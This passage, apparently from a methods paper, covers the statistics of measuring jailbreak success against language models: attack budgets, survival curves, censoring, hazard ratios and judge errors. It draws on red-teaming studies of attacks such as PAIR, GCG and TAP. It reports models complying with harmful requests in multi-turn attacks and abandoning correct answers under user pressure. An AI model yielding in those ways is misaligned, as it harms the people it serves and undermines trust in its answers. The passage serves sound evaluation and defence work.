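He et al. argue that target calls should be the common unit for black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's replies. Every such attack has to make target calls, and a tester can count them exactly, whereas outsiders generally can't calculate the computation behind a closed model's reply. Calls also constrain real attackers, because providers restrict them and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests.

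Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to measure the budget in computation because equal numbers of steps can take very different amounts of work. For example, a single step of the gradient-based attack GCG evaluates 128 candidate strings before the target model generates one response. They estimate the arithmetic operations needed to process a text as 2NL, where N is the model's number of parameters and L is the text's length in tokens. They also add the computation used by any attacker model and by the judge.

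Measuring the budget in computing operations instead of steps can change which attack looks stronger. Against a version of Tulu 3 trained on preference data (examples of better and worse replies), PAIR succeeded on 75% of goals within ten steps and a template-based attack on 67%. But to reach a 50% success rate, PAIR needed an average of 80 trillion operations per goal, while the template-based attack needed only 41 trillion.

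Computation is less helpful for comparing target models of different sizes. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, the template-based attack's success rate within ten steps fell only from 99% to 94%, but the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate rose from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion operations. Some of that increase comes from the formula, which counts 14 times as many operations for each token from the larger model, even if the attack needs no more tries. Someone attacking a hosted model doesn't supply the computation to run it, and doesn't need an automated judge if they read the replies themselves.

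Measuring the attack budget in any single unit hides trade-offs. On Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM reached a 60% success rate on JailbreakBench with one target call per goal, but it made an average of 17.5 calls to its own attacker model. PAIR needed 13 target calls but only 7.1 attacker calls. *SIR* (2026) allowed two attacks on computer-using agents ten rounds each, but one of them ran many rounds of preparation with other models before each attempt. Results also depend on the choice of attacker model. When He et al. replaced one 7-billion-parameter attacker model with another of the same size, the AutoDAN attack's average success rate on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0% with the same 100 target calls.

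A third option is to measure the budget in money. *AMT-X* (2026) puts the cost of its multi-turn attack at $0.067 per run, with 31% going to the attacker model and the rest to the target models. A price combines different kinds of work in one figure, but it changes whenever a provider changes its rates.

For closed models, the number of target calls is the most practical main budget, with attacker calls reported next to it. Computation is more informative for open models that attackers can run themselves. Multi-turn tests should record both calls and computation, because the conversation history grows and a late call usually needs more computation than the first. He and colleagues' protocol doesn't yet cover multi-turn attacks.

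### What developers could publish

Conley and Chang write that Anthropic's public Risk Reports focus on thresholds for catastrophic capabilities rather than detailed single-turn and multi-turn results. They want developers to publish success rates for each type of attack strategy with every new model, and to document how settings such as reasoning affect safety. They don't ask for success rates at several attack budgets, and their own report doesn't break down its results by number of turns.

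Adding those rates would usually require no extra attacks. A developer that gives every goal the same limit of 100 calls and records the call on which each first success occurs can already calculate the success rates at 1, 5 and 10 calls. These rates can be misleading if the attacker plans around its limit. An attacker that expects 100 calls may spend the first five setting up later ones, so its success rate after five calls would understate what it could do with a limit of five.

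## Which common calculations go wrong when runs stop at success?

A success rate at a given limit doesn't show how quickly an attack works, so testers often add a second figure, such as a success rate per turn or an average number of turns. Several obvious formulas for these figures give wrong answers when runs stop at the first success. We can measure the errors with the invented Systems A and B because we know their true hazards. System A's hazard is 5% throughout, while System B's is 30% on the soft fifth of goals and 0.5% on the hard ones. The figures for both systems are long-run averages, so collecting more data would not remove the errors.

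### Averaging 1/T

An attack that succeeds at turn 4 took four turns to produce one success, which looks like a rate of 25%. It is tempting to calculate such a rate for each run and average them. But if the hazard is a constant p and every run continues until it succeeds, the expected value of 1/T is

−p ln p / (1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For System A this comes to 15.8%, about three times the true 5%.

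The 5% of runs that succeed at turn 1 count as 100% each, so they alone bring the average to 5%. Every other run adds to it, because 1/T is never zero. The relative error is larger for more resistant systems. A hazard of 30% appears as 51.6%, or 1.7 times its true value, while a hazard of 1% appears as 4.7%. This shrinks the differences between systems, so hazards of 1% and 5%, which differ by a factor of five, produce averages that differ by a factor of only 3.4.

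A turn limit doesn't help much. With a limit of 20 turns on System A, the average is 14.7% if the tester counts failed runs as zero and 22.9% if the tester excludes them.

One sound alternative is ASR@1, the share of runs that succeed at turn 1, though it ignores all later turns. If the hazard is constant, the tester can instead divide the number of successes by the total number of turns. For 100 runs that all continue to success on System A, this gives 5.05% on average. To remove the small remaining error, the tester can use (r − 1) / (N − 1), where r is the number of successes (at least two) and N is the total number of turns.

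Some uses of 1/T are legitimate. In *PsychJail*, the attacking model's training reward includes the judge's score at turn t divided by t, to encourage early success. When the researchers removed this division, the average success rate against one target model fell from 93.0% to 90.4%. A reward only has to rank conversations in the order the trainer wants, so it doesn't matter that its average is not a probability of success.

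### Averaging turns over successful runs only

Failed runs have no known T, so many testers leave them out and report the average turn of success. On System A with a 20-turn limit, that average is 8.8 turns, while the true mean of T is 20, because the average omits runs that would have needed more than 20 turns. The average would be 2.9 with a 5-turn limit and 19.4 with a 100-turn limit.

The error can also reverse a comparison. With the same 20-turn limit, the average on System B is 5.3 turns, so attacks seem to succeed sooner on System B than on System A. System B's true mean is 161 turns, and the average is so much lower because the calculation leaves out most of the hard goals.

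Something similar happens in the results of *PsychJail*, which tested 543 goals per target model with a limit of five turns per run. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper. The last column is a new calculation that counts each failed run as five turns.

| Target model | Success within 5 turns | Average turn of success | Average with failures counted as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 1.20 | 1.95 |
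| Gemma 2 9B | 81.6% | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2% | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.1% | 1.37 | 1.58 |

The average turn of success leaves out goals where the attack failed, so it can be misleading when comparing models. In *PsychJail*, Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest average and Mistral 7B the highest, but the attack failed on about 20% of goals against Llama and only 6% against Mistral. Some goals that took two or three turns against Mistral may have been failures against Llama, and so were left out of Llama's average. *PsychJail* reports success rates by turn next to the averages, so readers can see the difference in failure rates.

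The last column is a restricted mean, the average of T or the limit, whichever is smaller. When all runs have the same limit, it equals

average turn of success × ASR + limit × (1 − ASR)

With a 20-turn limit, the restricted mean time to first success is 12.8 turns on System A and 15.9 on System B. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* reports the same quantity for its agents, calculated as the area under the survival curve up to step 20. A report needs to give the limit next to the restricted mean, because the mean can't exceed it. An unrestricted mean is often unusable, since it is infinite if the attack can never succeed on some goals.

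Even the recorded turn may not be T, the turn of the first success. Menon and Cheng ran the gradient-based attack GCG for its full 250 steps on every goal, then recorded the step at which the attack's loss was lowest. That step may not be the first that would have drawn out a harmful reply, and the attacker had to run all 250 steps to find it.

### Dividing successes by all turns

Dividing total successes by total turns correctly estimates System A's 5% success rate per turn at any turn limit. With a limit of k turns, the expected number of successes per run is 1 − 0.95ᵏ and the expected number of turns is (1 − 0.95ᵏ) / 0.05, so the ratio is always 5%. On System B, the result depends on the limit. The table also shows the reciprocal, the average number of turns per success.

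| Turn limit | System A: successes per turn | System B: successes per turn | System A: turns per success | System B: turns per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 6.4% | 20 | 16 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 4.1% | 20 | 24 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 20 | 36 |
| 20 | 5.0% | 1.7% | 20 | 58 |

System B does not change between the rows. If Nₜ runs reach turn t and the hazard there is hₜ, the expected pooled rate is the sum of Nₜhₜ divided by the sum of Nₜ, which is the average hazard weighted by how many runs reach each turn. Hard goals make up 80% of System B's goals but supply 96% of the turns, because runs on soft goals usually end early and most runs on hard goals use all 20 turns.

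In practice, hazards can fall steeply from one turn to the next. According to *PsychJail*'s rates for Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on 67% of goals at turn 1, 34% of the goals still unmet at turn 2, and 7% of those left at turn 3. Dividing all successes by all turns up to the first success or the turn limit gives about 41%, far from the hazard at turn 1 or turn 3.

Counts of successes by turn aren't enough to establish that the hazard falls. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that 247 of the TAP attack's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, and it concludes that further steps bring diminishing returns. A constant hazard could produce the same share, but only if at least about 80% of all attempts eventually succeeded. Distinguishing a constant hazard from a falling one requires the number of attempts still unsuccessful before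 each step.

Reporting a separate hazard for each turn, along with the number of runs that reached it, fixes this problem. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* does something similar with a regression that has a separate baseline for each step. ASR@k also avoids the problem because it counts every goal once.

### What "cost per success" can describe

*TRACE* uses the reciprocal ratio to measure how much its defence against multi-turn attacks increases an attacker's effort. It counts each failed goal as the maximum effort the attack allows, and divides the average effort per goal by the success rate to get the effort per success. It then divides the defended model's figure by the undefended model's. The defence multiplied the effort per success by 3.1 for the AMA attack and by 122 for the ICON attack.

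This calculation is valid for an attacker who works through a long list of goals, drops each at the turn limit and doesn't mind which ones succeed. In the long run, such an attacker's total turns divided by total successes approaches the ratio in *TRACE*. Against System B, this attacker would need 58 turns per success with a 20-turn limit, but only 16 with a single turn per goal. An attacker who needs one specific goal would take an average of 3.3 turns if the goal is soft and 200 if it is hard. *TRACE* compares its measure to "expected guesswork" in password research, the expected number of attempts before an attacker gets in. For System A, both measures equal 20 turns. For System B with a 20-turn limit, the *TRACE* measure is 58 turns and expected guesswork is 161.

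The figure of 122 for ICON is also very imprecise. The attack succeeded on 104 of 120 goals against the undefended model and 2 of 120 against the defended one. That fall in successes contributes a factor of 52, and the average number of attempts, which can't exceed six, contributes the remaining factor of about 2.3. With one more success against the defended model, the figure would have been about 81, and with one fewer, about 244. Using Wilson's interval for 2 successes in 120 and holding everything else fixed, the plausible range is roughly 35 to 440.

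Multipliers for different attacks don't measure the same kind of effort. *TRACE* counts turns for X-Teaming and Crescendo, attempts for ActorAttack, FITD and ICON, and search iterations for CoA and AMA. Dividing by the effort needed without the defense cancels the unit, but an extra attempt may still contain many turns. For Crescendo, the drop from 89 successful goals to 17 explains the entire 5.2 multiplier, so the average number of turns can hardly have changed. Reporting the success rate and average effort separately would make this clear.

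### How many observations are there?

A hundred runs against System B with a 20-turn limit contain about 1,590 turns. Using 1,590 as the sample size for a confidence interval wrongly treats every turn as an independent trial. Turns in one run share a goal, and in real conversations each reply also depends on the earlier ones. The results also affect the number of turns, because a run continues only after a failure.

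In this example the interval suffers little. The margin of error around 1.7% is 0.64 percentage points if turns are independent and 0.69 if the calculation respects the grouping by goal. A run that stops at success can contain only one success, so successes can't pile up within it. (Both intervals are far from the 6.4% rate at turn 1, because a margin of error doesn't correct the choice of quantity.)

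The error is much larger when a tester runs each goal several times. Suppose the tester draws 20 goals and runs each one ten times against System B, with a five-turn limit. The true ASR@5 is 18.6%. Treating the 200 runs as independent gives a margin of about 5.4 points, but the correct margin is about 14.5, because the estimate depends far more on whether the draw includes two soft goals or six than on chance in individual runs. For estimating ASR@5 in the population, these 200 runs are about as precise as 28 runs on 28 different goals. If the tester only wants to describe those 20 goals, the repeated runs are much more useful, and the margin is about 3 points.

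A common way to get a suitable interval is to resample goals. The tester draws goals at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, and keeps all the runs and turns for each goal drawn. The tester then recalculates the success rate, repeats the procedure a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Davidov and colleagues use the same grouping in their proofs, which allow responses to one prompt to depend on each other in any way but require the prompts to be independent draws. *PsychJail* resamples whole conversations when measuring the variety of tactics that succeed, but judges each tactic's success rate with a formula that assumes turns are independent.

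Resampling doesn't make up for testing very few goals. With five, as in Owiredu-Ashley's pilot, it only draws repeatedly from those five and can't represent kinds of goals missing from the test. It also doesn't correct for a tester who keeps checking the results and stops the campaign when the interval looks good.

### Runs with shorter limits

Suppose a coin toss before each run sets its limit at either 5 or 20 turns, and the tester wants ASR@20. If a run reaches a 5-turn limit without a success, its outcome at turn 20 is unknown. Counting such runs as failures gives the wrong ASR@20, and so does dropping them.

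| Treatment | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR@20 | 64.2% | 27.6% |
| Count unfinished short runs as failures | 43.4% | 23.1% |
| Drop unfinished short runs | 70.8% | 39.0% |
| Drop all short runs, including successes | 64.2% | 27.6% |

Counting unfinished runs, those that reached the short limit without success, as failures is correct only if none would have succeeded later. Dropping them overstates the success rate, because the short runs that succeeded stay in the data. Dropping every run with the short limit is fair, because a coin toss set the limits regardless of the goal, but it discards half the data. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool of survival analysis, keeps all the runs and uses each one for as many turns as it lasted.

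Another remedy is to weight the results. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) faced the same two errors when predicting how many steps an AI agent would need to finish a task. They wanted an upper bound that would hold for 90% of tasks, but a limited budget forced them to stop some runs before reaching it. Counting every stopped run as exceeding the bound made the bounds too high, and ignoring the unseen cases made them too low. They instead weighted each observed case by the inverse of the probability that the run's limit would allow it to be observed.

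For 200 runs on System A, the method counts each of the roughly 45 successes by turn 5 once, because both limits allow them. It counts each of the roughly 42 successes between turns 6 and 20 twice, because only half the runs could have lasted that long. The weighted total is about 129, or 64% of 200.

Large weights make the estimate noisy because a success that had a 1% chance of being observed would count 100 times. Maor Lotan and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability of observation. They also fill in unseen outcomes with a model's estimates and add a correction that averages to zero even if the model is wrong. In their tests on software engineering and document retrieval, weighting alone gave bounds that were safe but unnecessarily high. The full method, which also chose how to allocate the budget, came closer to 90%.

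### When the attacker gives up

The weights are easy to calculate when a coin toss sets the limit. But an attacker usually gives up because a conversation looks unpromising, so the unfinished runs are harder than the rest. Statisticians call this informative censoring. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) attributes it mainly to a hidden factor that affects both when observation ends and when the event would happen. In red teaming, that factor could be how hard it is to get the target model to comply with a goal.

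Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 goals on System B with a 20-turn limit. By turn 5 the attack has succeeded on 186, leaving 34 soft goals and 780 hard ones. If the attacker can recognise most hard goals by then and abandons 702 of them, 112 runs continue, and 39 of those (35%) succeed by turn 20. A tester who assumes that the abandoned runs would have succeeded at the same rate would estimate ASR@20 at 47%, when the true figure is 27.6%. Kaplan–Meier would also give 47%, because it relies on the same assumption.

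Counting the abandoned runs as failures gives 22.5%. That is the correct answer if giving up is part of the attack under test and the question is how likely this attacker is to succeed within 20 turns. If the attacker always starts a new conversation on the same goal after abandoning one, the tester can count target calls across all the conversations and so observe the attack until it succeeds or the calls run out.

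The 22.5% understates what a more persistent attacker could achieve. The tester can tell from the log only that the answer lies between 22.5% and 92.7%, depending on how many of the 702 abandoned runs would have succeeded. Maor Lotan and colleagues suggest that a workplace where employees sometimes stop an agent early could narrow a similar range by continuing a random selection of the stopped runs in a sandbox. A red-teaming tester could likewise pick, say, 140 of the 702 abandoned conversations at random and continue them to turn 20. About ten would succeed, and each would count as five. Adding those 50 or so to the 225 observed successes brings the estimate to about 27.6%. The tester has to save each conversation in a form that can be resumed, and the attacker has to keep trying on goals it had abandoned.

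## How is success by turn estimated when run limits differ?

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the hazard at each turn from the runs that took that turn, then multiplies the results into a survival curve.

### Ten runs, turn by turn

Let nₜ be the number of runs that took turn t and dₜ the number that succeeded at it. The estimated hazard is dₜ / nₜ, and the estimated survival curve is

S(k) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) … (1 − dₖ/nₖ)

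The estimate of ASR@k is 1 − S(k). Each hₜ is estimated as dₜ / nₜ because this value maximizes the probability of the whole log. A run that succeeds at turn 4 has probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)h₄, and a run that reaches its limit at turn 3 without success has probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃). Multiplying these probabilities for all runs gives, for each turn, one factor hₜ per success and one factor 1 − hₜ per failure, and the product is largest when hₜ = dₜ / nₜ.

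In an invented test of ten goals with one run each, five runs succeed, at turns 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6. The other five end without success, two at a three-turn limit and three at an eight-turn limit.

| Turn | Runs taking the turn | Successes | Hazard | Survival | ASR@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 22% | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 56% | 44% |
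| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 42% | 58% |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 42% | 58% |

Counting the two short runs as failures gives an ASR@8 of 5 in 10, or 50%, and dropping them gives 5 in 8, or 62.5%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 58%. Survival falls from 70% after turn 3 to 42% after turn 8, so a run still going after turn 3 has an estimated 40% chance of succeeding by turn 8. This is equivalent to counting each short run as 0.4 of a success, for a total of 5.8 successes in 10 runs.

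That credit is justified only if the limits were unrelated to how the runs were going. The curve also ends at turn 8, so this log can't support an estimate of ASR@20.

If all runs have the same limit and none quits early, the product equals the share of runs without a success. *Too much information* (2022) makes this point about a similar problem, timing logic-solving programs when researchers stop some of them early.

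*SaFeR-Steer* tests models with scripted dialogues of one to ten turns, 6.34 on average, so a safe four-turn dialogue shows only that T > 4. It helps that the scripts' lengths can't depend on the target model's replies. But the scripts introduce risky requests at different turns after a safe opening, and a script's length may be related to when the risk appears. If so, long dialogues that are still safe at turn 4 would poorly represent short ones that end there. It is also unclear what a fifth turn would mean for a script that has only four.

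### Margins of error

Greenwood's formula, from 1926, gives the variance of the estimated survival curve:

Var S(k) ≈ S(k)² × Σ dₜ / (nₜ(nₜ − dₜ))

The sum runs over turns 1 to k. For the ten runs, it is 1/90 + 2/63 + 1/20 + 1/12, or 0.176, and the standard error of ASR@8 is 0.42 × √0.176, or about 18 percentage points. Nearly half of the sum comes from the single success at turn 6, when only four runs were left. Late turns are usually the least certain part of a curve because few runs are left by then.

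Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 23% to 93%. This method can give limits below 0% or above 100%, so Talokar and colleagues calculate their intervals for log(−log S(k)) and convert the endpoints back. Doing the same here gives 29% to 89%. Each interval has 95% coverage for one turn chosen in advance, not for the whole curve at once. Greenwood's formula can't be used if no attack has succeeded, because it then gives a margin of zero. If 100 runs on separate goals all reach turn k without success, a one-sided 95% upper limit for ASR@k is about 3%.

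The formula assumes that runs are independent. If there are several runs per goal, the tester can instead resample goals and recompute the whole curve each time. Resampling can also fail in very small tests. About 3% of resamples from the ten invented goals would include none of the three runs that lasted eight turns, and the curve would then either reach 100% or stop early.

Grouping matters for Talokar and colleagues' data because their 176 prompts are four versions of each of 44 harmful tasks. They report results separately for the 88 prompts that name the agent's tools and the 88 that don't, so each half contains two versions of each task. For GPT-5.1 without tool names, the success rate is 49.8% with a margin of error of 10.2 points, close to the 10.4 points that the textbook formula gives for 88 independent prompts. If both versions of a task always had the same outcome, there would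 effectively be only 44 observations and the margin would be 14.8 points. The correct margin is probably between 10.4 and 14.8 points.

### Average turns and average target calls

When limits differ, the restricted mean has to come from the survival curve. A run takes turn t only if the attack failed at every earlier turn, so the average number of turns used up to a limit of k is

1 + S(1) + S(2) + … + S(k − 1)

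For the ten runs and a limit of eight turns, this is 1 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.70 + 0.56 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.42, or 5.26 turns. Dividing the 45 turns in the log by ten gives only 4.5 because the two short runs could not go past turn three. The successful runs alone average 3 turns.

If each turn makes one target call and runs stop at success, "average target calls" is the restricted mean number of turns. When all runs have the same limit, it equals the total number of calls divided by the number of goals. Owiredu-Ashley's average of 7.67 rounds was a restricted mean with a limit of ten rounds. If an attack retries or rewrites messages, the tester should measure time in calls from the start.

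Talokar and colleagues use a summary score that adds up the success rates at every budget. It contains nearly the same information as the restricted mean, because it equals the limit minus the restricted mean, plus the success rate at the limit. For the ten runs, the score is 8 − 5.26 + 0.58 = 3.32, which is also the sum of the last column in the table above.

Turn numbering can shift a restricted mean by nearly a whole turn. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* reports an average of 16.47 steps, with 82.45% of its agents lasting all 20. If each of those agents counted as 20 steps, they alone would contribute 16.49 to the average, more than the reported total. The reported average is consistent with numbering the steps from 0 to 19, as the experiment's description does.

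### Hazard ratios and odds ratios

A survival curve describes one group of runs. To estimate how a setting such as language or reasoning changes the hazard, testers usually use regression, most often the Cox model. The statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) covers the Cox model, Kaplan–Meier curves and the log-rank test, which checks whether two groups have the same survival curve.

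For conversations, a logistic regression is often simpler. It has the form

log(hₜ / (1 − hₜ)) = αₜ + βx

where αₜ is a separate baseline for each turn, x is 1 for runs with the setting and 0 for the rest, and β measures the effect. The tester gives every turn its own row of data, marked 1 for success and 0 for failure. The ten invented runs become 45 rows with five 1s. With no x in the model, the fitted hazards are exactly those of the Kaplan–Meier table. A turn without successes, such as turn 3, causes trouble because its αₜ would have to be minus infinity, so testers often merge neighbouring turns or assume a smooth curve.

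The quantity exp(β) is an odds ratio. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* fitted this model to agents that could take a small reward at any step or wait for a larger one. At a given step, the odds of taking the small reward were 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as children as for those told to act as adults. With that odds ratio, a hazard of 1% for the adult agents corresponds to 8% for the child agents, while a hazard of 20% corresponds to 68%, which is only 3.4 times as high.

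The Cox model multiplies the hazard itself:

hₜ(x) = baseline hazard at turn t × exp(βx)

Here exp(β) is the hazard ratio. At each turn with a success, the calculation compares the run that succeeded with all the others still going. The estimate of β is the value that makes these outcomes most likely. The baseline is the same for all the runs and cancels out, so the analyst doesn't have to specify how it changes over time. David Cox designed the method for continuous time, where two events rarely coincide. In red teaming, many runs succeed at the same turn, so software has to approximate the order of the ties, a step the logistic model doesn't need.

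The same hazard ratio can correspond to different ratios of success rates, depending on the number of turns. Suppose an attack has a 30% hazard at every turn and a new setting has a hazard ratio of 0.57. After one turn the success rates are 30% and 17%, but after ten turns they are 97% and 85%.

Both models, in the forms above, also assume that the effect is the same at every turn. The invented Systems A and B violate this assumption badly. System B's hazard is 1.28 times System A's at turn 1 and 0.34 times at turn 6, so no single hazard ratio can show that System B's hazard is higher at first and lower later. Testers can let β vary by turn or report the curves.

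### Attempts as time in *Helpful to a Fault*

Talokar and colleagues tested agents, which are language models that can use tools, and measured time in attack plans. The attack succeeded within ten plans on about 85% of prompts against Qwen3-Next, 68% against DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% against Gemini 3 Flash, 44% against GPT-5.1 and 29% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures average the results with and without tool names.

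Talokar and colleagues used a Cox regression to test whether attacks work better in some languages than in others. They attacked three of the models in English and six other languages, basing all the attacks on the same English plans. Because some harmful requests are much harder than others, they stratified the regression by intent, which gives each request its own baseline hazard. The regression then compares languages only within a request, so a request that never succeeded in any language doesn't affect the hazard ratios.

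Five of the 18 hazard ratios had a 95% interval that excluded 1. If language made no difference, we would expect about one to do so by chance. Against Qwen3-Next, the hazard was lower than in English for Telugu (0.44 to 0.74) and Hindi (0.62 to 0.98). Against Gemini 3 Flash, it was higher for French (1.04 to 1.64), Ukrainian (1.11 to 1.79) and Urdu (1.18 to 2.08). GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. The Hindi and French results are weak because their intervals only just exclude 1, but the Telugu result is hard to attribute to chance.

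Even so, the lower hazard for Telugu doesn't show that Qwen3-Next is safer in that language. The conversations suggested that the agent often went along with the request but used its tools imperfectly, so the output didn't fulfil the attacker's aim. A hazard ratio compares how often the recorded event happens, so it doesn't distinguish refusals from failed attempts to comply.

### Wrong answers in *Time-To-Inconsistency*

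*Time-To-Inconsistency* studied a different failure, in which a model gives up a correct answer under pressure. Nine models answered 700 questions from 39 subjects. When a model's first answer was right, up to eight follow-ups challenged it, for example by asking whether the model was sure or by claiming expertise. T is the turn of the first wrong answer. The data cover 36,951 turns.

The researchers used numerical representations of the text to measure how much the meaning changed from each message to the next. In the Cox model, an abrupt change was associated with a much higher hazard, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Greater total change since the start of the conversation was associated with a lower hazard, and the paper calls this accumulated drift "genuinely protective".

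The evidence for abrupt changes is suggestive, but the follow-ups came from only eight templates. The distance between two messages therefore depends largely on which templates were used consecutively, and a particularly effective template may explain a high hazard. The effect also varied over the conversation (p = 0.032 in a test of the constant-ratio assumption), so the ratio of 4.7 is at best an average.

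The claim about accumulated drift is weaker. Drift can only accumulate in a conversation that keeps going, and conversations that have withstood several changes of direction are likely to be those with easy questions or robust models. They would have a low hazard even if drift had no protective effect. In support of the claim, the paper notes that the Cox model agrees with accelerated failure time models, which assume that each factor stretches or shrinks T itself. These models estimate that accumulated drift multiplies T by 1.4 to 2.6. But both kinds of model used the same conversations, so their agreement can't rule out a selection effect in the data. Another result in the paper suggests the opposite of the claim, since conversations in the top quarter for accumulated drift had a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group.

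The paper's preference for the accelerated failure time models is based partly on their lower average squared prediction error, 0.18 against 0.34 for Cox. The scores for the last turn make that comparison doubtful. One of the preferred models has an error of 0.000 at turn 8, which would require perfect predictions for all 140 test conversations, including the 52 that never failed. More likely, conversations censored at turn 8 were left out of the score, which would reward a model for predicting that every conversation fails.

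### Why a hazard falls

Selection is just as much of a problem when hazards fall from turn to turn. The target model may become more resistant during a conversation, for instance because an early refusal makes later refusals more likely. But the hazard could also fall because the easy goals have already succeeded and left the sample, as with System B, where each goal's hazard is constant.

The hazards in *PsychJail* against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67% to 34% to 7% over the first three turns, which has two possible explanations. The conversations may have hardened the model, in which case every goal could have had those three hazards. Or the goals may have differed. If 80.4% of goals had a constant hazard of 83.6% and the rest could never succeed, the success rate would be 67.2% after one turn, 78.3% after two, 80.1% after three and 80.4% after five, close to the actual 67.2%, 78.3%, 79.7%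 and 80.3%. The counts from one run per goal aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

A rising hazard is more informative than a falling one, because the loss of easy goals can only lower the average. Against Mistral 7B, *PsychJail*'s hazard rose from 63% at turn 1 to 76% at turn 2 before falling to 28%. The second turn must therefore have had a better chance of success than the first on at least some goals.

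*AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% for single-turn attacks and 86% for five-turn attacks, and suggests that long conversations weaken the model's defences. A constant hazard of 35% per turn would give 88% after five turns, so these two numbers are not evidence of weakening, but they don't rule it out. If easy goals left the sample and the average hazard still stayed close to 35%, the hazard on the remaining goals may have risen.

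Combining different target models creates the same illusion. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, 6.2% of all agents took the reward at the first opportunity, and the hazard was low afterwards. When each model was analyzed separately, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike, and Llama 3.1 8B had two peaks.

When each of Talokar and colleagues' plans starts a new conversation, earlier refusals can't make the target model more resistant, so a hazard that falls from plan to plan must come from differences between goals or from the attacker trying its best plans first.

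### Testing whether conversations harden a model

Comparing conversations that began with a refusal to those that didn't cannot show how much the refusal itself affected later success. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites red-teaming results by Singhania and colleagues in which the success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. The refusal may have influenced the later replies, but models are also more likely to refuse the hardest goals in their first reply.

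Jordan's own experiment avoids the problem by asking every question under every condition. Nine models received 60 questions, each requesting a negative opinion about some type of institution. Each question was asked alone, after a harmless question on the same topic, after an unrelated request that the model was expected to refuse, and after a more extreme version of the question. Each combination ran ten times in new conversations. No question could drop out of the sample after an early success, so differences between conditions reflect the earlier turn.

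An unrelated refusal significantly reduced compliance on five models, by 11.8 to 30.5 percentage points, but raised it by 16.8 points on Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5. A harmless first question reduced compliance on all nine models. The more extreme version of the question raised compliance from 29.3% to 65.8% on Opus 5 but lowered it from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two models were about equally compliant when asked directly. Hardening therefore happens, but it depends on the model and on what came before.

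The effect also depends on the request. A smaller test used requests from public benchmarks, most of which asked for usable content such as instructions or code. In that test, the more extreme opening request did not significantly increase compliance for any model, and Opus 5 became 13.3 points less compliant. The 60 opinion questions are very different from the harmful goals of most red teaming, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

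Red teamers can adapt the design by taking the goals still unmet after five turns and choosing half at random to restart in a new conversation. On System B, the new conversations would succeed at their first turn 1.7% of the time, the same as the hazard at turn 6 of the continued ones, because almost all the remaining goals are hard. If all goals had been equally difficult and the earlier turns had made the model more resistant, the success rate in new conversations would return to the original 6.4%. Distinguishing 1.7% from 6.4% with 80% power takes about 275 goals in each half. The next message should be identical in both halves and make sense without the earlier turns. Otherwise the comparison also measures the attacker's skill at writing opening messages.

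## What do judge errors do to a test that stops on success?

The calculations so far assume that the judge makes no mistakes. When a judge reads one response per goal, each mistake affects one verdict, but in a test that stops at the first success, the judge can make a mistake at every turn.

### A 2% error rate over twenty turns

Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses as successful attacks, and the target model never complies. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in a 20-turn run is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The chance is 10% after five turns and 87% after 100 target calls.

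The next table applies this judge to the invented Systems A and B, on the assumption that it never misses a real success.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR@20 | 64.2% | 27.6% |
| ASR@20 according to the judge | 76.1% | 51.7% |
| Goals with a declared success that was real | 55.1% | 25.5% |

The judge's errors add 12 percentage points to System A's measured success rate and 24 to System B's. The increase is larger for System B because it is more resistant, so more of its runs go on long enough to produce a false positive. About half of System B's declared successes are false.

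Deleting the false successes leaves a rate that is too low, because some of the runs that a false positive stopped would have succeeded later. For System A, the result is 55.1%, nine points below the true rate.

A false negative, or missed success, lets the run continue and delays the recorded T. The length of the delay depends on what the target model does next. For example, a judge might miss 20% of harmful responses. If the model keeps complying, the judge will usually catch the next one, and the average delay is only a quarter of a turn. If the harmful response was a one-off, the attack has to succeed again. System A's hazard would then appear to be 4% instead of 5%, and its ASR@20 would appear to be 55.8%.

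### Errors that cluster

The 33% figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge instead misread every reply in 2% of conversations, its average error rate would still be 2%, but only 2% of harmless runs would end in a false success. If all the errors came from a tenth of the goals, on which the judge was wrong 20% of the time, the figure would be about 10%. A tester therefore can't work out how many runs are wrong from the per-response error rate alone.

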